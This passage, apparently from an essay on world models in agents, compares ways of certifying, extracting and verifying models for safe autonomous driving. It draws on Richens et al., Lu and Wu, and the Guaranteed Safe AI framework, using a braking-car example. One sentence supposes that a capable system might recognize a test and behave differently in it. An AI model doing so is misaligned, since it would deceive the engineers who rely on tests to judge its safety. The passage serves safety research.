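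Lu, Wu and colleagues (*World Models in Pieces*, 2026) object that no realistic agent is equally competent everywhere. They prove that if a memoryless, non-random policy is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will exceed that rate on some long enough goal. This shows how demanding the theorem's assumption is, but doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the goal depth in advance.

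Their alternative certifies one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices must reflect that transition's real probability. For goals with up to 100 sub-goals, their limit on the error was 0.67%, while the formula of Richens and colleagues gave 5.31%.

In another test, in a maze with 625 cells, agents found nearly optimal routes between a key and a door when these were at certified transitions. The agents often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification.

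However, to certify a transition, a tester needs to know its real probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues prove that behaviour alone isn't enough, because a tester can always invent a different world in which an incompetent agent's behaviour looks competent. For example, the braking car at 17.7 m/s on a wet road behaves exactly like a competent car on a dry one.

### Inspecting a hidden model, or using it as a veto

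Richens and colleagues see their theorem as good for safety. If people can extract an accurate model from any sufficiently capable agent, they can use it to check the agent's plans. The model also becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks.

In practice, this would be hard for a robot. Even the small random world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and the proof uses up to n questions for each. A car's speed and position vary continuously, so the number of combinations is unlimited unless engineers round the values.

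The more serious problem is that the agent has to be competent in the real world. If it is competent only in its simulator, the model extracted from it would contain the simulator's probabilities, including any that are wrong. To trust the extracted model on a real road, engineers would first have to know that the agent does well there, which is what they wanted to learn from the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that a simulator could supply the probabilities for certification. But if the same simulator trained the agent, its probabilities could match the extracted model's perfectly even when both are wrong.

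Researchers can also look for a model in the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues note that this can reveal knowledge that the agent's behaviour doesn't show, for example because the agent plans badly. But researchers usually have to supply part of the answer, such as a list of possible states, so it can be unclear whether the model was in the agent or in the tool used to find it.

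A model hidden in the weights can't block dangerous actions by itself. The theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Engineers would have to extract the model and run it alongside the policy, which would make it a carried model. The extracted model would also be a poor safeguard against the policy's own mistakes. If the policy has learned to drive for a friction of 0.8, the extracted model will classify 17.7 m/s as safe.

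### A model that the verifier holds

A world model can also protect people without being part of the training program or the agent. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee that has three components: a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee covers the agent together with the hardware and software around it, so the agent can be model-free.

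The braking car is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose the specification requires that the car never hit an obstacle that appears 20 m away, and the world model allows any friction from 0.4 to 0.9. Stopping distance gets shorter as friction rises, so the verifier only has to check 0.4. At 12.5 m/s the car stops in 19.9 m and passes. At 17.7 m/s it needs 40 m and fails, however well it did in training. The check doesn't depend on how the policy learned its speed, and engineers who didn't build the training simulator can write the verifier's model.

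Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough confidence. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They accept that tests in randomized simulators give stronger evidence than ordinary tests. But every test assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the test, and that assumption can fail. For example, people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once the cars are familiar. A sufficiently capable system might also recognize a test and behave differently in it.

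The hard part is building the model. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which for a car includes what other people might do. When in doubt, it should overstate the danger where possible. Overstating makes the proof easier but the car slower, and if pedestrians in the model can step out at any distance, the verifier can only approve a speed of zero. The proof also can't protect the driver from the crate on the back seat if the specification mentions only collisions.

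### The arrangements compared

The table assumes that each arrangement works as its designers intended.

| Arrangement | Rare dangers it covers | Adapts at work | Can veto an action | Can people inspect the model? | Who notices an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, one simulator | Those in the simulator | No | No | Yes, but not what the policy kept of it | Engineers, in tests or after an accident |
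| Fixed policy, randomized simulators | Those in any of the simulators | No | No | Same as above | Engineers, if the simulators disagree or a test fails |
| Policy with memory, randomized simulators | Those in any of the simulators | Yes, to conditions like those in training | No | Partly, through its memory | The policy, if the error looks like a familiar condition |
| Model hidden in a general agent | Often only common events | Depends on the agent | Only after extraction | In principle, with many questions | Testers with outside data |
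| Physics engine on board | Those the engineers wrote in | Yes, if it can measure what changed | Yes | Yes | The agent, if it compares predictions with results |
| Learned model on board | Those in its data | Yes, after new data | Yes | Partly | The agent, usually after the error has had some effect |
| Model held by a verifier before release | Those in the verifier's model | No | Only by blocking the release | Yes | Engineers, if they monitor the model's assumptions |

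Engineers can combine these arrangements. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, can start from a simulator and correct it with real data. A simulator could supply the rare crashes, a verifier could reject a policy that exploits the simulator's faults, and an onboard model could help the agent respond to conditions that change after release. Each model helps most if its errors differ from the others', so using the same physics engine for all three would add little protection.

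A combination that needs less computation would keep the training simulator on board only as an alarm. The policy would choose every action, and the car would compare the simulator's predictions with its sensor readings. If the car measured more slip after light braking than the simulator predicted for a friction of 0.8, it could slow down or hand over to a person. Detecting that the training no longer applied wouldn't require planning or an estimate of the real friction.
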